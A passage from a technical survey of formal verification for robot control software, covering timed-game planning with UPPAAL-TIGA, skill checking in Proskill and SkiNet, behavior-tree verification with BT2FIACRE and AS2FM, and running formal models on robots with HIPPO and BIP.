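This support may never come, since Verimag promises only basic maintenance for *RTD-Finder* and states "no future plans" on the tool's page. The offline proofs about robots in BIP therefore come from the models without execution times, and real-time BIP has been used on robots to check timing while they run.

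## Checking plans and skill programs

Dala's safety rules protect the robot from mistakes in the deliberation layer, which sends the requests. Model checkers can also search for these mistakes directly, in a planner's output and in the skills that carry it out.

A planner cannot know exactly how long a drive will take, so many planners produce flexible plans, which give a range of times for each step. The robot chooses some of these times, such as when to start taking a picture, but others, such as when a drive ends, depend on the terrain. A flexible plan is dynamically controllable if the robot can always choose its own times so that the plan succeeds, knowing only what has happened so far.

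### Plans as timed games

A timed game automaton is a timed automaton whose actions are either controllable or uncontrollable. The robot decides when to take controllable actions, while uncontrollable ones can happen at any moment the model allows. A strategy specifies at each point whether the robot should wait or which controllable action it should take. A strategy is winning if every run that follows it reaches a goal state and stays in safe states until then. UPPAAL-TIGA, an extension of UPPAAL, searches for a winning strategy using the query A[ Safe U Goal ], where U means "until".

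*Planning Robust Temporal Plans* (Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues, 2007) uses three locations (not started, in progress and done) to model the task of taking a picture. The edge that starts the task is controllable and resets a clock x. The edge that ends it is uncontrollable and has the guard x ≥ 2. The invariant x ≤ 4 applies while the task is in progress, so a picture takes 2 to 4 time units.

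Suppose a robot with two cameras has to finish two pictures within 6 time units. Each picture may take up to 4 time units, so the robot must start both by time 2 to be certain of finishing on time. It cannot always wait for the first picture to end before starting the second, because a picture started at time 0 may not end until time 4.

With only one camera, the robot has to take the pictures one after the other. The second picture may then end as late as time 8, so no strategy can guarantee a deadline of 6. An ordinary E<> query would still give a positive answer, because both pictures are on time if each takes 3 units. For a plan, we need to know whether the robot can succeed however long the pictures take, and solving the game determines this.

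UPPAAL-TIGA searches forward until it finds a run that reaches the goal. It then works backwards through the explored states to find those from which the robot can force a win. If the initial state is not among them, it resumes the forward search. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, as *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) notes, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the model. The same paper studies games with delayed control, which real robots also face.

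### Timed games compared with a planner

Abdeddaïm and colleagues compared UPPAAL-TIGA with IxTeT, a planner that LAAS used on its robots. IxTeT describes a plan with constraints on the times between events. It adds actions and constraints until nothing in the plan conflicts or lacks a cause, and it backtracks whenever the plan stops being dynamically controllable.

A UPPAAL-TIGA strategy has an advantage over an IxTeT plan because it can include alternatives that depend on when an event occurs. In one example, a photographer is waiting for a film star who will leave a hotel between 5 and 10 p.m., and the newspaper can use the picture before 8 p.m. or after 11 p.m. With the UPPAAL-TIGA strategy, the photographer sends the picture immediately if the star appears by 8, and otherwise waits until 11. With the IxTeT plan, the photographer always sends it after 11.

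IxTeT has other advantages. It can calculate the duration of a drive from the distance, whereas the timed game needs a table of the shortest and longest durations for every pair of locations. It also leaves the order of independent tasks open, while UPPAAL-TIGA's strategies fix it. Some of these strategies included pointless actions, such as moving a rover's cameras down and up again while the rover waited to contact an orbiter. Adding constraints on when the cameras could move prevented this and made the search faster.

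Abdeddaïm and colleagues timed UPPAAL-TIGA and IxTeT on rover missions with up to eight pictures and two communications. UPPAAL-TIGA took less than 25 seconds to establish that a mission was impossible, even with eight pictures, while IxTeT ran out of memory on the largest of these impossible missions. This speed matters when a robot has to replan after a failure and needs to know quickly whether its goals are still achievable. However, UPPAAL-TIGA also ran out of memory at eight pictures when the model assigned costs to actions to discourage useless ones. The researchers concluded that the better choice depends on the problem.

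### Checking a finished plan

Later researchers kept the planner and used the game to check its plans. *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) did this for plans made of timelines. A timeline lists the successive values of one part of the system, such as "pointing at the planet" and "communicating", with an earliest and a latest time for each change. The model represents each timeline as one automaton, and the values and durations allowed for that part of the system as another. An observer automaton enters an error location if the plan breaks a rule.

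Their test plans covered up to ten days of a spacecraft's observations, communications and maintenance. The longest check, with five timelines, took just over 8 seconds. The uncertainty in these plans was small, since activities of about two minutes could overrun by at most 10 seconds.

In *Generating Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution* (2011), Orlandini, Finzi and colleagues went further by using the winning strategy to execute the plan. Their case study was a rover from a European Space Agency project whose functional layer combined GenoM and BIP. The observer's rules resemble Dala's but also require the camera mount to be in its safe position while the rover drives.

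The table gives some of their times for plans in which the ends of activities could vary by up to 20 seconds.

| Pictures | Communication windows | Planning | Checking the plan | Generating the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 s | 54 s | 186 s |
| 5 | 1 | 4.1 s | 373 s | 923 s |
| 5 | 3 | 252 s | 36 s | 117 s |

The last two rows show that a plan that is easy to find can be hard to check. With one communication window, the planner had few constraints and produced a very flexible plan, so UPPAAL-TIGA had many possible runs to check. Planning took much longer with three windows, but the resulting plan was less flexible.

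The plans for five pictures cover 550 seconds, so generating the controller for the third row took longer than the mission. For one or two pictures, generation usually took about a second or less, which suits a rover that plans only a short way ahead. Orlandini and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation, with random durations within the declared ranges.

In these flexible plans, only the timing is uncertain, but a real drive can also fail, and the robot may then need to do something else. *A game-theoretic approach to timeline-based planning with uncertainty* (2018) describes the usual two-step process, in which the planner PLATINUm produces a flexible plan and then checks whether it is controllable. *Controller Synthesis for Timeline-based Games* (2023) points out that some problems have no flexible plan that is robust to the uncertain timings, but are easy to solve with a strategy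 that reacts to events. It therefore treats planning as a game. *Synthesis of timeline-based planning strategies avoiding determinization* (2025) continues this work without determinization, which converts an automaton with several possible next states into one with a single next state and can make it exponentially larger.

### Skills in Proskill

To carry out the steps of a plan, a robot needs skills, such as Ingrand's take-off skill for a drone. Proskill, Ingrand's language for writing skills, has four main elements, which a compiler translates into FIACRE.

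| Element | Example | FIACRE translation |
|---|---|---|
| State variable | battery, which is Good, Low or Critical | A variable, and a process that enters an error state after a forbidden change |
| Event | battery_to_critical | A process that updates the variable when the event arrives |
| Basic skill | takeoff | A process that calls one command and chooses among its possible outcomes |
| Composite skill | uav_mission | A process with states for its instructions, and another process for each parallel branch |

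For offline checking, the compiler adds an environment process that can produce any event or interruption at any time. This can reveal unrealistic declarations. In one of Ingrand's examples, the declarations allow the battery to go from Good to Low and from Low to Critical, but not directly from Good to Critical. The environment can send battery_to_critical while the battery is Good, which makes the error state reachable. The programmer then has to allow the direct change or restrict the environment.

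The takeoff skill calls the functional layer's take-off command. It has the following parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The drone is on the ground, its battery is Good, its position estimate is Valid, and motion is Free |
| Effect at the start | motion becomes Controlled |
| Invariants | motion stays Controlled, and the battery does not become Critical |
| Time interval | 1 to 3 seconds |
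| Outcomes | One success, at_altitude, and two failures, grounded and emergency |

The variable motion works like a lock. Take-off can start only if it is Free, and every outcome of the command sets it back to Free. In the version for offline checking, the state that represents the running command looks roughly like this:

```
from run
  select
     wait [1, 3]; motion := Free; status := success
  [] wait [1, 3]; motion := Free; status := failure
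  [] interrupt_takeoff; motion := Free; status := interrupted
  [] wait [0, 0]; on (battery = Critical);
     motion := Free; status := failed_inv
  end;
  to idle
```

The checker explores every branch, much as it does for GotoPosition's compute_speed codel. It has no model of propellers or altitude. The proof also omits the height of the climb, because FIACRE has no decimal numbers.

Proskill distinguishes effects, which are changes the program itself makes to the state variables, from postconditions, which are values the programmer expects and the program only checks. After a successful take-off, for example, the program sets motion to Free (an effect) and checks that flight_status is InAir (a postcondition).

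Composite skills combine other skills with tests, loops, waits and parallel branches. The skill uav_mission starts the drone, waits for a valid position estimate and takes off to 3 meters. One branch then runs the camera while the other flies the drone to two waypoints. Afterwards, the drone lands and shuts down. A separate monitor skill lands it if the battery becomes critical.

### Results for the drone survey

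The survey program has seven state variables, six basic skills, one composite skill and the battery monitor. It translates into 1,400 lines of FIACRE, which compile into a net with 97 places and 153 transitions. TINA took 112 hours and 17 minutes on one processor core to build the state space, which has 1,545,614,784 state classes, about 140 times as many as the model of Mana's wheel component.

Ingrand then checked a set of properties that Proskill generates by default. They cover whether state variables can change in forbidden ways, whether each basic skill can run, succeed, fail or be interrupted, and whether its invariant can fail. For composite skills, they also cover whether the skill can finish too early or too late.

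The invariant of the landing skill can never fail, because nothing in this program can make it false. Ingrand found this puzzling but correct. Such a result may mean that a safeguard is unnecessary or that the programmer left out the event it should guard against.

The main skill, uav_mission, should take 60 to 120 seconds, but it failed its timing check because it can take less or more. Ingrand attributes this to the wait for a valid position estimate, which has no time limit. That explains the late finishes, but the early ones probably come from runs in which take-off fails and the mission ends soon after. If so, the interval is reasonable for a successful mission but not for every mission.

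All the default properties concern whether some state is reachable, and they do not cover everything a drone operator needs to know. In the published program, if the flight to the last waypoint fails, uav_mission reports a failure and ends without calling the landing skill. The drone would then depend on the battery monitor to land. A programmer could find this problem by adding the property that the drone has landed whenever the mission ends. Ingrand suggests another useful property, that a critical battery during flight leads to a landing command within one time unit, but reports no result for it.

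These results partly support Ingrand's argument that the deliberation layer is easier to verify. The translation was automatic and exhaustive checking succeeded, whereas it failed for the full navigation software of the same kind of drone. But checking a mission with six basic skills took almost five days, and the state space must be rebuilt after a change to the program. Ingrand says state explosion is the limiting factor and proposes a more abstract model for offline checking.

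### SkiNet and an earlier translation

Proskill borrows much of its design from a skill language developed at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. In *SkiNet, A Petri Net Generation Tool*, Pelletier, Lesire and colleagues (2022) translate programs in that language directly into Petri nets and check them with TINA's tools. The nets contain no timing, so the tools cannot verify that a skill finishes within a given interval, but checking is much faster. An example with three skills for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, took less than a minute, and no program they tried took more than a few minutes. They still expect exponential growth as programs get larger.

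SkiNet found an error in the Spot program. The skill go_to, which moves the robot, could start only when the variable control_mode was Idle, and it set control_mode to Busy. If the operator took manual control or the motors lost power during the movement, an invariant failed and the skill ended, but control_mode stayed Busy, so no skill could ever start again. The fix was to set control_mode back to Idle when an invariant fails.

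An ordinary deadlock check missed the error because the operator could still switch between manual and automatic control forever. Pelletier and colleagues instead checked whether each skill could still be started from every reachable state. They expressed this property in computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas can refer to the different ways a run may continue. Linear temporal logic cannot express it because its formulas are evaluated on one run at a time.

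Work on checking such programs goes back at least to 2000, when Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan translated TDL task descriptions for the model checker SMV in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They could check for deadlocks and for two tasks using the same resource at once. Their translation did not support loops, recursion or delays in seconds, and they tried it only on small examples. A similar translation of fault-diagnosis models was more successful in practice, revealing minor bugs in the models for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft after extensive conventional testing.

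### Proved logic and assumed effects

Simmons and colleagues distinguish a program's internal correctness from its external correctness. Internal correctness concerns the program's own logic, such as whether it can get stuck. External correctness concerns whether the program and its environment together do what the designers require. They address only internal correctness because they consider modeling the environment very complex and poorly understood.

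The results for Proskill and SkiNet also concern internal correctness. The checker assumes that every command has one of its declared outcomes, with the declared effects, and proves what follows from the program. It cannot prove that the robot's commands behave this way.

Checking a take-off skill can go wrong if the programmer declares flight_status = InAir as an effect of success instead of a postcondition. Suppose no event changes this variable and the program sends the drone to a waypoint only after take-off has succeeded. TINA can then prove that flight_status is InAir whenever the drone receives a waypoint.

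Suppose that the real take-off command reports success as soon as the propellers reach full speed, and that a strap is holding the drone down. The program sets flight_status to InAir and sends a waypoint to a drone that is still on the ground. The theorem still holds for the model, because the model has no run in which a take-off reports success but leaves the drone on the ground.

Ingrand's version handles this case better. Events set the value of flight_status, and the running program can check the postcondition against it. The offline model also lets these events happen at any time, so it includes runs in which take-off reports success but flight_status remains OnGround. This makes the proof more credible, but the state space is larger and fewer properties hold. The robot still depends on the sensor that produces the events.

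Even so, some declared effects remain assumptions. If the battery becomes critical during the climb, the takeoff skill ends and sets motion to Free. If all flight skills use motion as a lock, a checker can prove that no two are ever active at once. But if the flight controller takes half a second to stop the climb, the drone may receive a landing command while it is still going up.

A missing outcome is as serious as a wrong effect, because the checker never explores what happens after that outcome. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes how users of ONERA's skill architecture first run an automatic check of the program's logical consistency, then model each skill's possible faults and make sure that the robot detects and handles all of them. This still depends on people thinking of the faults.

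The distinction also matters for skills that a program generates. *VASO* (2026) checks these skills with a model checker. The first stage tests whether a new skill's rule is compatible with the robot's general rules. The checker tries to prove that no run satisfies all the rules together. If the proof succeeds, the system generates a new rule. A counterexample is a run that satisfies all the rules, so it shows that they are compatible. The paper says this stage checks "logical feasibility of the generated specification rather than behavioral correctness".

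Replacing the declared effects with a model of the functional layer would reduce the number of assumptions. Ingrand considered merging the Proskill and GenoM models for offline checking but thought it unlikely to work, because each model alone already comes close to state explosion. The merged model would also be of little use for checking whether the drone leaves the ground, since GenoM's models omit what the codels compute. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) combines the two levels more abstractly, by pairing a timed automaton with a planning problem whose actions have declared effects. Engineers would still have to show that the automaton matches the robot.

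## Checking behavior trees

Behavior trees are another common way to program what a robot does. Game developers introduced them to control characters, and roboticists adopted them because they are easy to read and reuse. Nav2, a popular navigation package for ROS 2, uses them to decide when to replan a route and what to try when the robot gets stuck. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) presents BT2FIACRE, a tool that translates behavior trees into FIACRE so that TINA can check them.

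### Ticks and statuses

A tick is a signal that starts at the root of the tree, usually at regular intervals, and passes from parents to children. Every node that receives a tick returns success, failure, or running to its parent, where running means the node's work is still under way. The leaves are actions, which command the robot, and conditions, which test something and never return running. The nodes above them determine which of their children receive the tick.

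| Node | Which children it ticks | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | From left to right, while they succeed | All children have succeeded | One child has failed |
| Fallback | From left to right, while they fail | One child has succeeded | All children have failed |
| Parallel, needing m successes from n children | All of them | At least m have succeeded | More than n − m have failed |
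| Decorator | Its only child | Depends on the type; an Inverter swaps success and failure | Depends on the type |

Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, use the example of a robot that picks up a ball.

```
Sequence
  Find ball
  Sequence
    Fallback
      Ball close?
      Approach ball
    Grasp ball
  Place ball
```

While the robot is looking for the ball, "Find ball" returns running, so the root also returns running and no other node receives the tick. Once the robot finds the ball, the tick reaches the fallback. If the ball is close, the condition succeeds and the fallback skips the approach. Otherwise, the robot drives to the ball. In either case, it then grasps the ball and places it.

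Sequences differ in what they do on the tick after a child has returned running. In the widely used library BehaviorTree.CPP and in BT2FIACRE, a plain Sequence resumes at that child, while a ReactiveSequence starts again from its first child. Suppose a sequence has the condition "Ball in gripper?" followed by the action "Place ball", and the robot drops the ball while "Place ball" is running. A plain Sequence continues with "Place ball" even though the gripper is empty, whereas a ReactiveSequence tests the condition again on the next tick and fails.

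### From nodes to processes

BT2FIACRE turns every node into a FIACRE process. The processes share an array with one record per node, with fields for the node's caller and latest status. To tick a child, a parent writes its own name into the child's caller field. The child does its work, stores its status and clears the caller field, which returns control to the parent.

The following code, with simplified names, shows how a Sequence ticks the last of its three children.

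```
from call_child_3
  wait [0, 0];
  node[child_3].caller := this_sequence;
  to await_child_3

from await_child_3
  wait [0, 0];
  on (node[child_3].caller = None);
  if (node[child_3].status = success) then
    next := 1; to success
  elsif (node[child_3].status = failure) then
    next := 1; to failure
  else
    next := 3; to running
  end
```

The variable `next` records which child the Sequence will start from on its next tick. If the third child is still running, the Sequence will go straight back to it.

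For offline checking, a condition nondeterministically returns success or failure, and an action nondeterministically returns any of the three statuses. The HIPPO engine can also execute the tree on a robot. The condition and action processes then call the robot's code, and all the other processes stay the same.

### Choices that the translation had to make

Behavior trees have no official formal definition, and their usual descriptions leave some cases undefined. Translating a behavior tree into a formal model requires settling these cases, which Ingrand counts as an advantage in *Documentation for BT2Fiacre*.

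One such case is a branch that is still running when its parent's result is already determined. Suppose a Parallel node needs one success, and a drone's camera finds its target while the drone is flying to a waypoint. The node has succeeded, but the flight continues. BT2FIACRE gives such nodes two options. With "halt", the node stops its running children, and the halt passes down to the actions, which call a stop function on the robot. With "wait", the node delays its result until no child is running. If both options are off, the tree could send the drone a new command while it is still flying to the waypoint.

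The duration of a tick is also open. By default, the root waits one time unit between ticks, and each tick passes through the tree in zero time. Programmers can instead make each action and condition take one unit, or make every node take one. Ingrand prefers the last option for checking timed properties, because fewer steps can then happen at the same instant, so the checker has fewer orderings to explore. The choice also affects what a time limit in a property means.

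Many behavior tree libraries keep variables on a "blackboard", a shared table that the robot's code reads and writes. BT2FIACRE instead lets programmers declare state variables, which become part of the FIACRE model and can hold a bounded integer or one of a few named values. A SetSV node updates a variable, and an Eval node tests or changes one. This makes the model more precise. If a C++ condition tests the battery, the checker has to consider both results every time, but a test in an Eval node gives the same result until the variable changes.

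### Results for three trees

Ingrand reports the following state spaces. Those for the drone and Nav2 trees were computed on a machine with a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 256 GB of memory.

| Tree | State classes | Transitions | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 20,783 | 103,111 | 0.5 s |
| Drone survey | 49,196,302 | 267,702,880 | 4,553 s |
| Nav2 navigation | 171,656,098 | 422,970,818 | 5,777 s |

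The rover charges its battery with solar panels, which it must fold away during storms. Its behavior tree is a Fallback with three branches. If the battery is low, the rover unfolds its panels. Otherwise, if there is a storm, it hibernates and folds them. Otherwise, it collects and sends data. TINA found that a storm can occur while the panels are unfolded. This is partly because the Fallback checks the battery first, so it never reaches the storm branch as long as the battery stays low and unfolding succeeds.

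The drone flies three laps of waypoints, each lap 2 m higher than the last, while searching for a target with its camera. The 38-node tree also monitors the battery and the position estimate. Its state space has about a thirtieth as many classes as that of the drone survey in Proskill. The missions differ, but timing probably explains part of the gap, because few steps in the tree take any time, whereas Proskill commands have a range of durations and events can arrive at any moment.

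BT2FIACRE generates default properties for every node to check whether it can finish, succeed, fail, return running and be halted. The results for the drone were as Ingrand expected. For example, no node can halt the actions that start the drone and the camera, because the Parallel node above them has its halt option off.

Nav2 adds its own control nodes, and TINA can check whether BT2FIACRE translates them correctly. If a Recovery node's main action fails, the node runs a recovery action and then tries the main action again. Using a small tree that allows one retry, Ingrand checked that the node fails immediately if the recovery action fails, and that it fails the second time the main action fails but not the first. For the full Nav2 tree, loading the state space into the checker selt took another 37 minutes. Checking each default property then took at most 85 seconds.

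The size of a behavior tree's state space is hard to predict from its number of nodes. A large tree can have a small state space, while a small tree with many loops and parallel branches can have one too large to check. Running several trees at once would make state explosion worse. Checking would also be too slow for a planner that changes the tree during the mission.

### How much the drone properties prove

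Ingrand also checked six properties written for the drone's mission, and TINA reported that all of them hold.

| Property | Type of check |
|---|---|
| If the battery is Critical, the drone attempts to land | LTL formula |
| If the battery is Low, the drone heads for the charging station | LTL formula |
| If localization fails, the drone attempts to land | LTL formula |
| If the camera's tracking action fails, the mission fails | LTL formula |
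| The drone flies no higher than 6 m | Absence of a state |
| After a Critical battery reading, the landing action receives a tick within 2 time units | Timed "leadsto" |

The 6 m property covers only the waypoints on the three laps. Their height is 2 × fls meters, where fls is the tree's variable for the flight level, and TINA proved that fls never exceeds 3. The tree already declares 3 as the variable's maximum, so the result may follow from the declaration alone. The property would still hold if a programmer changed the fixed height of the drone's last waypoint from 5 m to 50 m. Even for the laps, the proof limits only the height that the tree commands, and the height the drone reaches depends on its flight controller and position estimate.

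The four LTL formulas raise a different problem. As printed, they have the form

[] (premise) ⇒ <> (response).

The stated intent is that the response follows whenever the premise holds, which requires parentheses around the whole implication: [] (premise ⇒ <> response). According to LAAS-CNRS's *selt* manual, [] binds more tightly than ⇒. If selt received the formulas as printed, it parsed them as "if the premise holds at every moment of the run, the response eventually happens". Under that reading, the formulas are true in every run, whatever the response, because the premises are false at the start, when the battery is Good and the camera's action has not failed.

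This reading is based on the formulas as printed, and the checker may have received different ones. The compiler frac translates FIACRE properties for selt and could add brackets when it does. The grammar on LAAS-CNRS's *frac properties* page doesn't make clear which operator binds more tightly in those properties.

The run times fit the weaker reading. The battery, localization and camera formulas each took 0.001 s, while the 6 m property took 242 s and the timed property 49 s. To prove the intended versions of the first three, selt would normally have to search much of a graph with 49 million classes.

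The camera formula provides more evidence, because TINA reported that it is true although the intended property should be false in the offline model. In that model, a flight to a waypoint can return `running` forever. After the camera's action fails, the Parallel node can keep waiting for the flight, so the mission never ends or reports failure.

The timed battery property doesn't have this problem, because "leadsto" applies each time the premise becomes true, and it supports the intended battery property on its own. The other three properties need to be checked again with extra brackets or "leadsto", which should be quick because the state space already exists.

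The time limit in this property assumes that every node takes one time unit. On the drone, HIPPO used a unit of 100 ms, so 2 units would be 0.2 s. The limit covers the time from the end of the battery reading until the landing action receives its tick, but not the descent or the time between the battery becoming critical and the next reading.

That last delay can be long, as the published tree and its FIACRE code show. A plain Sequence reads the battery, checks that it isn't Critical and, if it is Low, sends the drone to the charging station. While the drone is flying there, the Sequence returns running and stores 3 in next. On the following tick it resumes at the flight and skips the battery reading. If the battery becomes critical during the flight, the tree doesn't detect this until the flight ends. The timed property still holds, because it applies only after a Critical reading. Changing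 the Sequence to a ReactiveSequence with its halt option on would make the tree read the battery on every tick and stop the flight if necessary.

The tree doesn't make the drone recharge either. The flight succeeds once the drone reaches the station, and the tick moves on towards the survey even if the battery is still Low. The charging station property covers only the start of the flight.

### Translations into temporal logic and BIP

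The rover example comes from earlier work by Biggar and Zamani. Their 2020 paper, *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic*, expresses the whole tree as an LTL formula instead of building a state machine for each node. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) extends the method to other kinds of robot controller.

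The programmer describes each action by a formula that states what the action guarantees about the world. For example, suppose a drone lands if there is a storm and otherwise takes photographs. The landing action never returns failure, and it guarantees that the drone is on the ground in the next state. With ○ for "in the next state", the formula for the tree is

Ψ = (storm ∧ ○landed) ∨ (¬storm ∧ φ),

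where φ describes the photography action. At every moment of a storm, the right-hand bracket is false, so the left-hand one must be true. It follows that [] (storm ⇒ ○landed), whatever φ says.

With this method, programmers can replace a subtree without checking the whole tree again if the new subtree succeeds and fails in the same situations and its formula implies the old one. For example, a landing action that also switches on a beacon guarantees ○landed ∧ ○beacon. This implies the old formula, ○landed, so every property proved for the old tree still holds.

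The guarantees are assumptions, like the declared effects of a skill, and a programmer has to write one for each action. The method also leaves out Parallel and Decorator nodes, both of which the drone's tree uses. Ingrand doubts whether the translation can be automatic.

*Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* (2024) presents xml2bip, a tool that automatically translates behavior trees into BIP, and proves that the translation is correct. Each node becomes a BIP component, and each link between a parent and a child becomes a set of interactions. BT2FIACRE has no such proof, although TINA can test how it translates individual nodes. LAAS-CNRS points out that the BIP work uses ordinary model checking instead of D-Finder and doesn't yet execute the tree with BIP's engine.

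One of the xml2bip examples is a behavior tree for a train, with a fault that lets the train move with its door open. LAAS-CNRS translated the same tree into FIACRE and found the same fault, in a state space of only 948 classes. The fault takes two passes through the tree to appear.

1. The train is standing still, so the tree sets the variable stop to 1. The door is closed, so the tree then increases the speed to 1.
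2. The speed is no longer 0, so the tree tries its next branch, which opens the door if stop is 1. Nothing has reset stop, so the door opens while the train is moving.

A single pass cannot reveal this fault, so the model has to run the tree repeatedly, as a real controller would.

### Checking the tree with its ROS 2 nodes

All these models reduce an action to its possible results or its guarantees, but *AS2FM* also models the ROS 2 programs that carry out the actions. Engineers describe these programs, the leaves of the tree and the environment as state machines in SCXML, a standard format. The tool reads the rest of the tree from the file that the robot uses. It then combines everything into a network of Markov decision processes (state machines whose steps can have probabilities) for statistical model checking.

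The case study is an assembly robot that may drop a block while moving it. The model has 14 state machines. The property requires the robot either to complete the move or, if the move is aborted, to start its recovery routine before a timeout. The checker estimated the probability that the property holds at 0.499, with 95 percent confidence and a maximum error of 0.01.

The simulated runs showed that the cause was a plain Sequence node, which checked for a fallen block only before the move began. If the block fell later, recovery never started. After the engineers changed the node to a ReactiveSequence, the estimate rose to 1. The published drone tree has the same kind of fault in its battery check.

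The engineers assumed that the block falls half the time, so the estimate of 0.499 doesn't describe a real robot. The assumption is useful for finding faults because about half the runs then test the recovery routine. The estimate of 1 isn't a proof, because even after 18,445 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 6,000.

Checking this model took less than a second on a laptop processor. The engineers also compared AS2FM with BehaVerify, which translates behavior trees for the model checker nuXmv (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, *BehaVerify*, 2026). The test had a robot reach random goals on a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids of up to about 110 cells per side, but its running time grew exponentially with grid size, while AS2FM's grew linearly. However, AS2FM's answers are estimates rather than proofs like BehaVerify's.

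### Models of the environment

Without information about the environment, a checker has to consider every result of every action. During the drone's survey, the camera and a flight run in parallel. Each can return three statuses, so a single tick has nine combinations. The checker has to explore the states these lead to, in combination with the battery level, the lap, the waypoint and the latest status of every other node. Some of the resulting runs are unrealistic, such as one where the drone reaches each waypoint on the tick after it sets off, or one where it loses and regains its position estimate on alternate ticks.

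A model of the environment can exclude such runs. Biggar and colleagues give an example with a solar-powered drone that has to photograph a location. The drone must never run out of power in the air or fly low in dangerous weather. They add the following rules to the actions' formulas:

- Calm weather cannot turn into a storm in one step, because wind comes first.
- The battery passes through its middle and low levels before it is empty.
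- In bright light, or in dim light at high altitude, the battery eventually recharges to at least its middle level.
- The weather eventually stays calm, the light eventually stays bright, and the drone eventually knows its goal.

The last rule is a fairness assumption, which excludes runs where the environment prevents progress forever. Without it, the drone might never take a photograph, because a storm might never end. To prove the intended camera property for Ingrand's drone, TINA would need a similar rule that every flight eventually succeeds or fails.

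Environment models can also make checking harder. Tracking how long the wind has been blowing, for example, requires extra states. Ingrand suggests giving each action a shortest and a longest duration, which would rule out instant flights but add timing constraints to the state space. The model's rules can also be wrong. A proof that assumes the battery level declines gradually no longer applies if a faulty sensor makes the reading jump from full to empty.

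The Mars rover shows why such rules are sometimes necessary. Putting the storm branch first would make the rover fold its panels even when its battery is low. But if the weather can change at any moment, a storm can still begin just after the panels unfold, so no tree that unfolds them can satisfy the property. The property could hold if the wind always rose early enough before a storm for the rover to fold its panels, and the rover started folding them as soon as the wind rose. Engineers would need either weather data to justify that assumption about the wind or a weaker property that allows the rover a few seconds to fold its panels after a storm begins.

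## Running the formal model on the robot

Engineers usually write or generate a robot's code separately from its formal model, so a proof about the model may not apply to the robot. *Hippo* (Hladik, Ingrand and colleagues, 2021) proposes to reduce this risk by running the model itself. Its engine, HIPPO, steps through a FIACRE model in real time and calls the robot's C or C++ functions at the points the model specifies. The BIP engine does the same for BIP models.

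Running the model is also useful when it is too large to check offline. An engine follows only one run, so it stores only the current state. It proves nothing about runs that have not happened, but it can check each step of the current run and react to a violation. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* takes this approach with a Robotnik robot whose models were too large for model checking.

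### Connecting the model to C and C++ functions

H-FIACRE extends FIACRE with event ports, which bring in events from outside the model, and tasks, which run external functions. Unlike GenoM's periodic tasks, each H-FIACRE task is a call to a single function. Ingrand explains both extensions with a program that detects triple mouse clicks. The offline version has three processes. The first produces clicks at arbitrary times. The second counts them and starts again if 0.2 seconds pass without another click. The third receives the triple clicks.

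To run the program with a real mouse, Ingrand replaces the first process with an event port and adds a task to the third. With slightly changed names, the new parts are:

```
event click : sync is c_click
task report () : nat is c_report_triple_click

from received
  start report ();
  to reporting

from reporting
  sync report result;
  to waiting
```

When the counting process is ready for a click, HIPPO calls the function c_click, and the port becomes active when that function returns. The keyword "start" launches c_report_triple_click in a separate thread, and "sync" waits for it to return and stores its result. The counting process is the same in both versions.

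GenoM's template treats codels in the same way, so a real call and its result replace the time interval and free choice used in the offline model. Event ports receive the clients' requests, so the running model needs no artificial client. The lecture slides *HIPPO* (Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues, 2021) report that the resulting model for the LAAS robot Minnie has 197 tasks, 9 event ports, 441 external functions and 1,780 transitions.

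### How the engines choose the next step

HIPPO advances in ticks of a fixed length, such as 1 ms, which the engineer sets. At each tick, it does the following:

1. It advances its clock and checks which functions have finished and which events have arrived.
2. It fires the transitions that are now due.
3. It hands newly started functions to a pool of threads, which the operating system schedules.

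LAAS-CNRS's documentation for HIPPO requires every "wait" to have a single exact value, such as [200, 200]. The engine's behavior is therefore deterministic, because it never has to pick a moment within an interval. Runs can still differ because of factors outside the model, namely when events arrive, how long functions take and what they return.

HIPPO registers the end of a function only at a tick, so a codel that takes 0.3 ms can count as taking a full millisecond if ticks are 1 ms apart. This matters on a drone whose fastest tasks repeat every millisecond. LAAS runs HIPPO at 10 kHz on its drone, which gives ten ticks per 1 ms period.

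Bensalem and colleagues describe how the BIP engine alternates between two phases. In the first, all the components wait while the engine works out which interactions their states and the connectors' guards allow. The engine discards those with lower priority, selects one of the rest, and copies any data the connector transfers. In the second phase, the components in that interaction run their transitions in their own threads, then report which transitions they can take next.

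The real-time version of the engine also uses the periods and WCETs in the model to schedule steps, and it warns when the robot violates a timing constraint.

### What execution costs

Bensalem and colleagues measured the BIP engine's overhead on the rover Dala. In each run, the rover drove to one location, took pictures and returned. It made five runs with ordinary GenoM components and five with the BIP model.

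| Measurement | GenoM | BIP |
|---|---|---|
| Total processor time | 27.31 s | 279.27 s |
| Processor time of the wheel component | 1.68 s | 107.63 s |
| Processor time of the camera component | 10.46 s | 32.25 s |
| Processor load just before the end | 6.3% | 52% |

BIP needed about ten times as much processor time overall, and 64 times as much for the wheel component. The main reason is that the engine recomputes all possible interactions in every cycle, and the wheel component has 227 of them. The engine also kept looping when there was nothing to do. Limiting it to 25 cycles per second halved the load.

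The mission took about four and a half minutes either way, and only about 4 seconds longer with BIP. Dala had processor time to spare, and most of the mission consisted of physical actions, such as driving 4 meters, which took about 30 seconds. The overhead might have been too much for a robot with a smaller computer or faster control loops.

For a fair comparison, the researchers left the safety rules out of these runs, so the figures do not include the overhead of checking them. They tested the rules in a longer mission with injected faults. The BIP engine blocked the resulting unsafe actions and reported them to the mission program, which took corrective action. The researchers documented this mission with a video but published no measurements.

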